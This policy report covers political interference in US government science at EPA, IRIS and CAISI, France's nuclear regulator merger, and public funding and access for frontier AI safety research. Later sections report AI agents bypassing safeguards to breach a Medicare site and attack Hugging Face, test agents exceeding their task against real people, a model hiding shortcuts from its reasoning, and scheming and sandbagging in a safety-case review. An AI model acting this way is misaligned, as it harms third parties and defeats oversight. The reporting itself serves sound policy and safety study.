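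The political interests behind government research don't always favour industry. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, was on a legal team that sued Monsanto over glyphosate, and his department is now paying for new studies of the chemical. Any bias in government research is harder to predict than bias in a company's research, because a company always wants its product to look safe, while a government's aims can change at the next election.

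### How EPA lost its research office

For decades, EPA had a separate Office of Research and Development, which did not write regulations. In July 2025, EPA announced that it would close the office. According to *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026), its replacement, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, is inside the Office of the Administrator, the political appointee who runs EPA.

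In June 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the change. Democrats said the new office put a "muzzle on scientists" (Bogardus, 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*). The subcommittee's Republican chair, Scott Franklin, warned EPA against stretching its scientific capacity too thin. The only witness was Maureen Gwinn, a career official in the new office, and Democrats objected that EPA had not sent a political appointee to answer for the decision.

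The admission in Graham's headline that the administration's priorities sway EPA's research is not very damaging by itself, since someone has to set priorities. Stopping finished work is more serious. Engadget's *EPA scientists were reportedly ordered to halt publication of research papers*, which summarises a 2025 *Washington Post* report, describes an order from political appointees for scientists in EPA's Office of Water to stop work on papers heading for publication until the papers had gone through a new review. The order exempted only papers for which a journal had already sent back proofs. Staff said nobody had given them a reason to pass on to the journals.

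Teresa Booeshaghi, who runs the new science office, told Townhall that the "biggest myth" was that EPA no longer did science. She cited work on PFAS, microplastics in drinking water and alternatives to animal tests, and said the research was now "aligned with the statutory and program needs". The case for alignment has some merit. Scientists who work closer to the people making decisions may do more useful research, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing staff once took little interest in the work of its separate research office.

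Congress also has a say in EPA's budget. The administration asked to cut it by more than half in 2025, but lawmakers cut it by just 3.5%, according to Newsmax's *EPA Boss Backs Big Budget Cuts but Congress Will Get Final Say* (2026). Congress did not, however, save the agency's research office.

### The dispute over IRIS

The Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) was an EPA programme that estimated how toxic chemicals are. From 1985 it produced more than 500 assessments, which typically gave the highest exposure that EPA's scientists considered safe. EPA kept IRIS apart from the offices that write regulations, to protect it from industry's influence. Those offices used its estimates to decide, for example, how much of a chemical a factory could emit. States and other countries also used the estimates.

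EPA has since moved most of the IRIS programme's scientists to other jobs. In a 2026 memo obtained by ProPublica, EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, directed the agency's offices to review any IRIS assessments they had used and suggested that outside users consider doing the same. He also cautioned against using the assessments in future regulations and gave the job of assessing toxicity to the offices that write the rules.

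Fotouhi argued that IRIS compounded cautious assumptions. If an assessor divides a dose by 10 for each of three uncertainties when dividing by 3 each time would have been enough, the total divisor is 1,000 instead of 27, and the limit is about 37 times stricter than it needs to be. Fotouhi also wrote that some "safe" levels end up far below those that occur in nature. That is a good reason to recheck a number, but it doesn't prove the number wrong, because natural substances can be harmful too, such as radon, a gas that causes lung cancer.

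Industry had complained for years that IRIS was too cautious. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a conservative administration, called for EPA to abolish it because of "questionable science" and billions of dollars in costs. More than a decade ago, independent scientists at the National Academies also criticised the organisation, length and clarity of IRIS reviews, although a later report found "significant progress".

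Critics of the memo expect companies to use it against rules they dislike. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and EPA, told ProPublica that anyone who wanted to ignore a permit could now say the IRIS number behind it was invalid. EPA replied that the memo does not allow anyone to ignore a regulation, and that the public could comment on any change to a standard or permit. Both points could be right, because the existing rules still apply, but a company that challenges one in court can now quote EPA's second-highest official on the weakness of the evidence behind it.

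The memo singles out ethylene oxide, a gas that hospital suppliers use to sterilise equipment. In 2016 IRIS concluded that it was a more potent cause of cancer than scientists had thought, and the Biden administration later tightened the rules. Fotouhi used to be a lawyer for Medline, which uses the gas. EPA says he has met all his ethics obligations.

If the problem is excessive caution, EPA could redo the assessments in which caution made the most difference and ask outside scientists to review the results. Fotouhi's argument doesn't justify casting doubt on all 500 assessments at once. It also doesn't explain why EPA has not released the assessment of PFNA, a PFAS chemical, that IRIS finished in April 2025. EPA could publish that assessment along with any objections.

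### Three interventions at CAISI

CAISI, which tests frontier AI models for the US government, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The administration intervened there three times in the spring of 2026.

In April the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in four days after he started, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same account. The Commerce Department said it chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through the hiring process, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes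 Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In both accounts, the administration picked a director and changed its mind within days. As a recent Anthropic employee, Burns would have had a conflict of interest in testing the company's models, but the department did not give that as its reason.

On May 5, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. The Commerce Department removed the details from its website within a week, according to a check of the site reported in Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Transformer also reported the removal and said the department had not explained it. Two of Transformer's sources said the tests continued.

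In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the pause was meant to last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. Officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The order set up a separate, classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, reproduces a letter in which Budd, a Republican, supported the security work but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

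Some assessments came out after the order to stop. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, is dated July 8. Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that another Chinese model completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of 10 attempts. Both reports included test results for American models and concluded that the best of these were better at hacking than the Chinese models.

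Security concerns alone don't explain this pattern well. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a public report on what it can do is at least as useful to an attacker as a similar report on a model that its developer controls. There may be better reasons to keep full assessments of American models secret, such as hiding the country's abilities from rivals or protecting companies' unreleased products. But if a government publishes mostly about foreign models, the public learns much less about the risks of domestic ones.

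The reports on the Chinese models may also have had gaps. The administration's 2025 AI plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Neither July report has a section on this. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). Khanna also asked for the reasons for the changes of director, the removal of the testing agreements from the website and the block on publishing assessments.

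CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Its previous director, Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST's director has been filling in. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It also cites two anonymous former officials who said that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

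CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still publishes guidance. In October it issued advice with the National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency on handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. In late November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about evaluation methods. Outsiders can read how CAISI thinks others should test models, but since June they have seen its results for American models mainly as comparisons in reports on Chinese ones.

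A government can also let researchers continue their work but ignore their findings. In 2026, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, one of which CAISI seems to have tested only days before. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders.

### What different protections guard against

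Several rules can make political interference harder, but each works against a different kind of interference.

| Protection | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A basis in law | An official abolishing the research body | The government cuts its budget or changes its topics |
| Separation from rule-writing | Staff adjusting a hazard estimate to fit the rule they want | The head of the agency overrules the scientists |
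| A right to publish | Officials suppressing finished work | Exceptions for security are too broad |
| Fixed-term leadership | A government firing a director over an unwelcome result | The government appoints someone compliant when the term ends |
| Outside review | Poor science and one-sided reporting | Reviewers see only what the agency shows them |
| Several funders | One funder stopping the work by withdrawing its money | The funders all want the same answer |

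A basis in law would probably have made the most difference at EPA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research office survived a reorganisation in 2026 because Congress had created it by law, but EPA dissolved its research office without needing a new law. IRIS was separate from rule-writing, but this did not protect it when the order came from the top of the agency.

CAISI's duties are not set out in law either. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do this, and Transformer argues that it would help protect CAISI from politics. The law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but unless it also required CAISI to publish its results, officials could still order CAISI to keep them secret.

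A right to publish needs an exception for dangerous details, especially in AI, where a report might explain how to get past a model's safeguards. The exception could be narrow. For example, the law could require publication within 90 days, except for any passages that an official identifies in writing as harmful, and let members of Congress with security clearance see the full text. Officials could then withhold a method of attack without hiding that a model failed its test.

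Fixed terms protect officials only to the extent that courts are willing to enforce them. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission serve five-year terms, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, four years before his term was due to end. Having several funders also helps. The Health Effects Institute kept working when EPA's main grants fell by almost half, partly because vehicle makers were still funding it.

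Congressional oversight is another check, but it is slow. In October 2026, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, was still trying to get EPA to answer earlier requests, according to the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). The minority party can ask questions but usually can't force an agency to answer.

### France's nuclear merger

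France recently gave up one of these protections. From 2002, a public institute called IRSN did nuclear safety research and gave technical advice, and a separate regulator, ASN, made the decisions. IRSN had roughly 1,700 staff and ASN about 500. On January 1, 2025, the two merged into the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR).

The French government proposed merging IRSN, the public institute for nuclear safety research, with ASN, the nuclear regulator. It was planning at least six new reactors and argued that one organisation could make decisions faster and recruit scarce specialists more easily. The National Assembly rejected the merger in 2023, but parliament passed a law in May 2024 to combine the two bodies. Many IRSN staff opposed it, and some went on strike. IRSN published its advice, so anyone could see when ASN decided not to follow it. Opponents feared that scientists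 and decision-makers in the same organisation would settle their disagreements in private.

The 2024 law is meant to prevent this by requiring ASNR to distinguish between the staff who assess a case and the staff who prepare the decision, and to publish its expert assessments. That keeps part of the old separation, although both groups now have the same bosses.

The merger may also have made the researchers more independent of ministers. Several ministries supervised IRSN, which was a state institute. ASNR is legally independent of the government, and its five commissioners serve six-year terms that cannot be renewed. A regulator's researchers can therefore work in the same organisation as its decision-makers without being under closer political control. EPA's reorganisation, by contrast, put research directly under a political appointee.

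ASNR is less than two years old, so it is too early to say whether the merger has weakened its research. One danger is that ASNR will move staff and money from long-term studies to urgent licensing work, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is doing. A good test will come when ASNR's experts advise against something the commissioners want to approve. If the public can read that advice, the merger will have done less harm than its opponents feared.

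### Whether research should answer to elected governments

Supporters of political control can reasonably argue that it is democratic, because taxpayers pay for the research and elect the people who decide how to spend their money. Scientists have favourite topics, and without oversight a research office may spend years on questions that no regulator needs answered. Voters who choose a government that wants less regulation can fairly expect its agencies to change direction.

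This is a good argument for letting elected governments choose what to research. It does not justify changing or hiding the findings, because voters need them to judge the government's choices. If EPA's leaders think a limit on a chemical would cost too much, they can say so and take responsibility for the risk, but nobody can hold them to account for that choice if they withhold the evidence of harm.

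One way to distinguish setting research priorities from suppressing findings is to ask whether the results were already known when officials intervened. EPA is setting priorities when it decides to spend more on microplastics and less on climate change. But the PFNA assessment was already finished, and the water scientists had papers on their way to journals. CAISI was still testing models when officials stopped it from publishing what it found.

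An official who expects a study to find harm can cancel it before it starts, much as a company can avoid testing its own product. Outsiders can't distinguish this from an ordinary change of priorities. Agencies could make such cancellations easier to spot by publishing a list of the studies they cancel, with reasons, and by letting outside scientists comment on the research plan.

Science is also hard to separate from politics when the evidence is uncertain. The number of rats that developed tumours at each dose is a fact, but how large a safety margin people should have depends partly on how much risk they are willing to accept, and elected officials have a good claim to decide that. IRIS combined the evidence and the safety margin in a single number, which is partly why Fotouhi could present a disagreement about caution as a flaw in the science. EPA could instead publish the scientists'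 estimate with its range of uncertainty, and have officials choose the margin separately and explain their choice.

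## What is spent on frontier AI safety research, and what outsiders can see

The EPA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been doing research for decades before politicians reorganised it. Public research on frontier AI is only a few years old, and the companies that build the models still do much of the safety research.

### Who does the research

Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers test their models for dangerous abilities, look for signs that a model deceives the people supervising it, and design safeguards. They can examine a model while it is still in training, and they don't need permission from anyone outside the company.

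Among public bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) of DSIT, the government department that then ran it, says that by March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff. It has access agreements with the main developers, and it publishes Inspect, free software that anyone can use to run tests. Some of its leaders came from these developers. For example, AISI lists a chief technology officer who used to lead OpenAI's governance team. In July 2026 the government announced that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported.

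CAISI does similar tests in the United States with far less money, and since June 2026 officials have restricted what it can publish. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and several other countries also have institutes. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI law.

University researchers and non-profit groups mostly study models that anyone can download, or pay for the same access as other customers. A few get more access. For example, METR, an American non-profit, has reviewed Anthropic's own reports on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Foundations, governments and companies all fund this research, but nobody appears to publish a current total for their spending.

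Universities also lack computing power. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The programme began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students shared computers, data and tools. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, worried that without it only large companies could do advanced AI research, and would do it in private.

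### What governments spend

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to an opinion column in Mint. Most of its future funding comes from the government's 2025 spending plans, which gave it £240 million over several years, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give a period for this money, so the annual amount is unclear. If AISI spent it evenly over three years, its budget would rise to about £106 million a year. The government also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate cases of AI agents going rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

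CAISI received $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British AISI's £66 million is worth roughly $90 million, about nine times as much.

A bill that Obernolte sponsored would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI would need. The committee's chair and its senior Democrat both supported an increase.

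Money alone would not get CAISI the staff it needs. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more at a company. He wanted CAISI to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". The bill also caps the number of critical technical experts CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too.

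### What companies spend

People who want to show how little governments spend on AI often compare government spending with what companies invest. In a debate on the British government's technology spending, Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, said that leading global companies were spending about £500 billion in a year, which is more than 7,000 times AISI's annual budget.

Most spending of this kind goes on data centres, which companies use to train models and run them for customers, so the ratio is a poor guide to whether AISI has enough money. Checking a nuclear reactor costs much less than building one, so the price of building reactors would be a similarly poor guide to whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research budget is large enough. A government could do excellent safety research on a tiny fraction of £500 billion, and spending much more would not guarantee good research.

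Knowing what the companies spend on safety research would be more useful, because it would show how much work the public bodies have to check and roughly what a serious programme costs. But the leading developers don't publish comparable figures for safety budgets or staff.

OpenAI has published one related number, in *Research acceleration* (2026): the work its researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that this was the largest absolute increase of any research category, and that OpenAI attributed it to new recruits and to existing staff changing their focus. Without the starting number, an outsider can't tell whether the increase came to 20 people or 200.

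Even a published total would need checking, as GAO found with the US government's spending on nanotechnology safety. AI companies would also be tempted to count generously, because much of their work has two purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell.

### The cost of AI for 100 public researchers

AI researchers now use AI agents for much of their work, and this has become a large expense. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices. If a public body had 100 researchers who each used that much on 250 days a year, the cost would be:

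100 × 250 × $2,400 = $60 million a year

That is six times CAISI's current funding, before the body has paid any salaries.

The cost of working as OpenAI does would be higher, since a few researchers use far more than the rest. One in ten used at least $23,000 a day. If 10 of the 100 public researchers used exactly $23,000 a day, another 40 used $2,400 and the other 50 used nothing, the annual cost would be $81.5 million. This is the lowest total that fits both of OpenAI's figures.

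AISI's directors also discussed these costs in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to Inc. Russia's (2026) summary of the letter, OpenAI's agents, at list prices, cost about twice as much in September as its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A public body that could match only the salaries would cover about a third of the combined cost.

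These estimates go out of date quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, and in September it was $1,500. The same calculation gives about $15 million for August and $37.5 million for September, although OpenAI may not have measured all three figures the same way.

A public body might also be able to spend less. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to use its own models, so its researchers may use agents for tasks that would not be worth the money elsewhere. Governments can negotiate discounts or accept free credits, although credits give the company some control over the work. And a researcher checking a safety argument may not need agents to run hundreds of experiments.

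In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate how good a model is at hacking, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester with little money has to give the model less computing power for each task, or fewer attempts. If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, a tester who can afford three attempts has a 73% chance of seeing only failures, compared with 4% for a tester who can afford 30.

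### Frontier AI beside nuclear power and medicines

Public spending on AI safety looks small compared with spending on medical research, but not compared with spending on nuclear safety research. The table's figures for medicines cover all research, because a trial that tests whether a drug works also collects evidence on its safety. The industry figure is a Congressional Budget Office estimate for 2019.

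| | Nuclear power (US) | Medicines (US) | Frontier AI (US and UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public research money** | $66.2 million for the regulator's research in 2026 | More than $40 billion a year through the National Institutes of Health | About £66 million a year for AISI and $10 million for CAISI |
| **Industry research money** | No published total for safety research | About $83 billion a year | Companies don't disclose safety spending |
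| **Number of developers** | A few reactor designers, with 95 reactors in operation | Hundreds of companies | A handful |
| **Legal access to data** | The regulator can demand data, inspect plants and refuse a licence | The FDA gets patients' results, can inspect clinics and can refuse approval | AISI and CAISI depend on agreements with developers |

AISI has a somewhat larger budget than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research programme. However, the Commission can demand whatever data it needs from licence applicants, so it can spend its research money on questions those data don't answer. AISI has to negotiate for access before it can begin work.

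The Commission's research also stays useful longer than frontier AI safety research, because the same reactors run for decades. Developers replace frontier AI models within months, so a test result soon describes a model that few people use. Good test methods stay useful longer than results, and because there are so few developers, the whole industry can use one method.

### What the developers keep secret

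Outsiders know least about the newest models. de Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments and independent researchers may therefore learn late what AI can do. They also acknowledged in their letter that many of its statistics came from the developers' own estimates. AISI probably has better access than any other public body, but it still relies on the companies for much of what it knows about their internal use of AI.

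A test before public release doesn't solve this problem, because a model can do damage before then. Developers already use unreleased models to write code and run experiments. If one of these models introduced a flaw into the software that trains or monitors the next model, the harm would be done before an outside tester saw either model.

Training is also hard to study from outside. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so part of the apparent improvement came from the model no longer writing down the shortcuts it took.

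Only Google could have found this mistake. An outsider who saw just the finished model's reasoning would have found fewer admitted shortcuts and might have concluded that the training had worked. A researcher needed to know how the penalty worked and compare the model's behaviour before and after it to discover the cause. Scientists elsewhere could deliberately repeat the mistake with a model that anyone can download and learn whether the effect is general, but they could not find out how often it happens at the leading companies. Google deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result, but outsiders can't know how many similar errors other developers have found and not published.

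Companies also control when people hear about accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the agent as a model that bypassed safeguards during training. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, officials did not know to check what the agent had seen or how it had got in.

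In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Researchers want to know how often such incidents happen and whether they are becoming more common. But outsiders can't tell whether a rise in published cases is due to agents misbehaving more often or companies becoming more open.

Public testers have accidents too. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its most dangerous hacking tests. By October it had tightened internet access, started to monitor tests as they ran and changed how it designed them,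 and could resume most of its work.

Developers also say little about some of their safety methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with poor information on subjects such as safety practices and testing before release. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) criticizes companies for citing internal tests as evidence of safety without releasing them in a form that others can repeat. Outsiders then have only the companies' summaries to rely on.

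Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full description of the filter that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon could help someone get around it, and a rival could copy an expensive training method. Both are good reasons not to publish such details, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from a public body that can protect secrets.

### What AISI has found

AISI has learned a lot through voluntary access, mainly about what models can do. It measures hacking ability partly by how long a task a model can complete on its own, based on the time a human expert would need. This length had been doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, which is more than fivefold growth a year, and the strongest models since then have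 improved even faster.

A government can use this trend to decide how quickly to strengthen its own computer systems. The trend would be hard to establish from companies' separate reports because each developer chooses its own tests, whereas AISI can give every model the same tests.

AISI's tests of closed models (those that only the developer can run) also give some warning of what open models, which anyone can download, may later be able to do. The best open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore only delay attackers until an open model has similar abilities and they can remove its safeguards.

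AISI has no power to stop a release, even when it finds a risk. In the House of Commons, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's tests had not prevented Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She asked whether the UK should review its voluntary approach. AISI's tests concentrate on threats such as hacking and biological weapons, so the Grok case provides little evidence about their quality. It shows that a government can have a respected testing body and still lack a way to prevent harms outside that body's remit.

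### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety argument

Outsiders can do a different kind of check when a developer publishes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend.

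Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. The company tested the model on tasks meant to measure both abilities and concluded that it was not capable enough to be dangerous in this way.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses methods from older safety-critical industries to look for weaknesses in the safety case. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They had limited contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft.

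The reviewers thought the company had not shown that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The fault got through the normal checks without anyone hiding it. The reviewers' other example is weaker because it falls short of their own definition of severe harm, which was a loss of more than $1 billion, or large numbers of deaths or casualties. In that case, faulty code lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

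Both cases undermine the idea that ordinary oversight reliably stops a single disastrous change, and the company's argument depended partly on that idea. Both were accidents, though, so they don't show that a scheming model could get away with deliberate sabotage.

The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use. They judged the situational awareness tests the same way. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

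The reviewers lacked several things that a safety engineer would normally ask for. The published case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It did not describe the oversight in practical terms or include a full hazard analysis, so the reviewers had to produce their own. With closer contact, they could have asked for the missing documents at the start instead of spending time on substitutes.

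It was also unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in any actual decision. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if the company had meant it as exploratory research. They praised it as unusually clear and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. The company had made its tests public.

The review took about four months of one person's time, which is very little compared with the cost of running agents. The reviewers found serious gaps in the reasoning without any special access to the model, but they could not check whether Google had closed them in private.

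### Legal powers to see more

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of access to frontier models. Under its AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can demand access to the model itself, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to test the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

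Three US states have passed laws that mostly require companies to disclose information:

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Can outsiders examine the model? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and supply documents on request | Yes, the Commission and experts it appoints |
| **California** SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No |
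| **New York** RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| **Illinois** SB 315, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents and have annual audits from 2028 | Independent auditors, from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The Illinois audit requirement is the first of its kind in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

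These laws might not have revealed the Medicare breach any sooner. California's law was already in force in June, but it defines critical incidents narrowly, mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in with minor effects may not qualify. Companies also send their reports to a California state office, which has no general duty to warn a foreign government.

The laws are also weak on unreleased models. California requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state does not see the models themselves, and the public has no right to see the models or the summaries. The EU's rules mostly cover models placed on the European market, so a model that stays inside an American laboratory may fall outside them.

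The state laws may not last in their present form. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a federal bill that would put CAISI into law, set safety rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws.

The UK has no comparable legal right to test frontier models. A minister told Parliament that AISI gets early access because developers respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. After the letter from AISI's directors, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent. He also offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI also planned to publish draft voluntary standards. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there.

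Voluntary access allowed AISI to begin work without waiting for a law, and companies may speak more freely to a partner than to an enforcer. But it works less well when a developer has something to hide, which is when the public most needs outside scrutiny.

### Contracts that deter outside testers

These laws mostly give powers to governments and auditors. An academic who wants to test a closed model still has to accept the developer's terms of service, which can prohibit the most useful experiments. To find out whether someone could trick a model into helping with an attack, a researcher has to try to trick it. Stanford HAI reported in February 2025 that the leading developers' terms prohibited such testing. A researcher who did it anyway risked losing their account or being sued.

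The group behind the Stanford brief had reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Many of these companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Some paid people who found security flaws, but few encouraged research on other kinds of harm. The companies may have changed their terms since then.

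Developers have difficulty telling researchers from criminals, because both look much the same when they probe for weaknesses. If a company allowed every suspicious request from anyone who claimed to be a scientist, many more people would falsely claim to be one.

The Stanford group proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a model in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Company policies and the US Justice Department already give similar protection to security researchers who study ordinary software. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours to California in June 2025. The law California passed that autumn protects employees who report dangers but has no safe harbour for outside testers.

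## The argument for government funding of frontier AI safety research

Anyone who wants governments to pay for research on frontier AI safety has to defend six premises:

1. Companies will leave important safety questions under-studied.
2. Regulators cannot rely on company studies alone.
3. Publicly funded researchers can get enough access to do useful work.
4. A budget that governments can afford would produce useful results in time.
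5. Ordering companies to do the research, paying auditors or relying on philanthropy would not do the job as well.
6. The funding would not do enough harm to cancel out its benefits.

Public research can study questions that companies leave unstudied, and it can check company studies that may be unreliable. Each of these needs would remain even if the other were met. But the argument also depends on all four of the other premises, because neither need justifies funding researchers who can't access the models or who finish too late.

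### Whether companies leave important questions unstudied

Aaron Dorshow makes the usual economic case in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Every developer would benefit from better ways to make AI reliable, but competition pushes each to spend on stronger models instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are slow, spread out or hard to trace. Many of these harms also fall on people who aren't customers, such as those whose faces appear in fake sexual images.

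In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 to look for gaps. About 39% were on better ways to train models with human feedback, and 24% were on interpretability, the study of what the computations inside a model mean. None were on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other or on containing a model that its developer doesn't trust. The count is more than two years old, so some of these gaps have probably closed, and it could not include work that the companies kept private.

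Companies' motives probably change more slowly than their published research. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do safety research that protects their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. They saw little commercial reason for companies to study interactions between AI systems, invent designs that are safe from the start, or deliberately build small misaligned models to test safety methods on.

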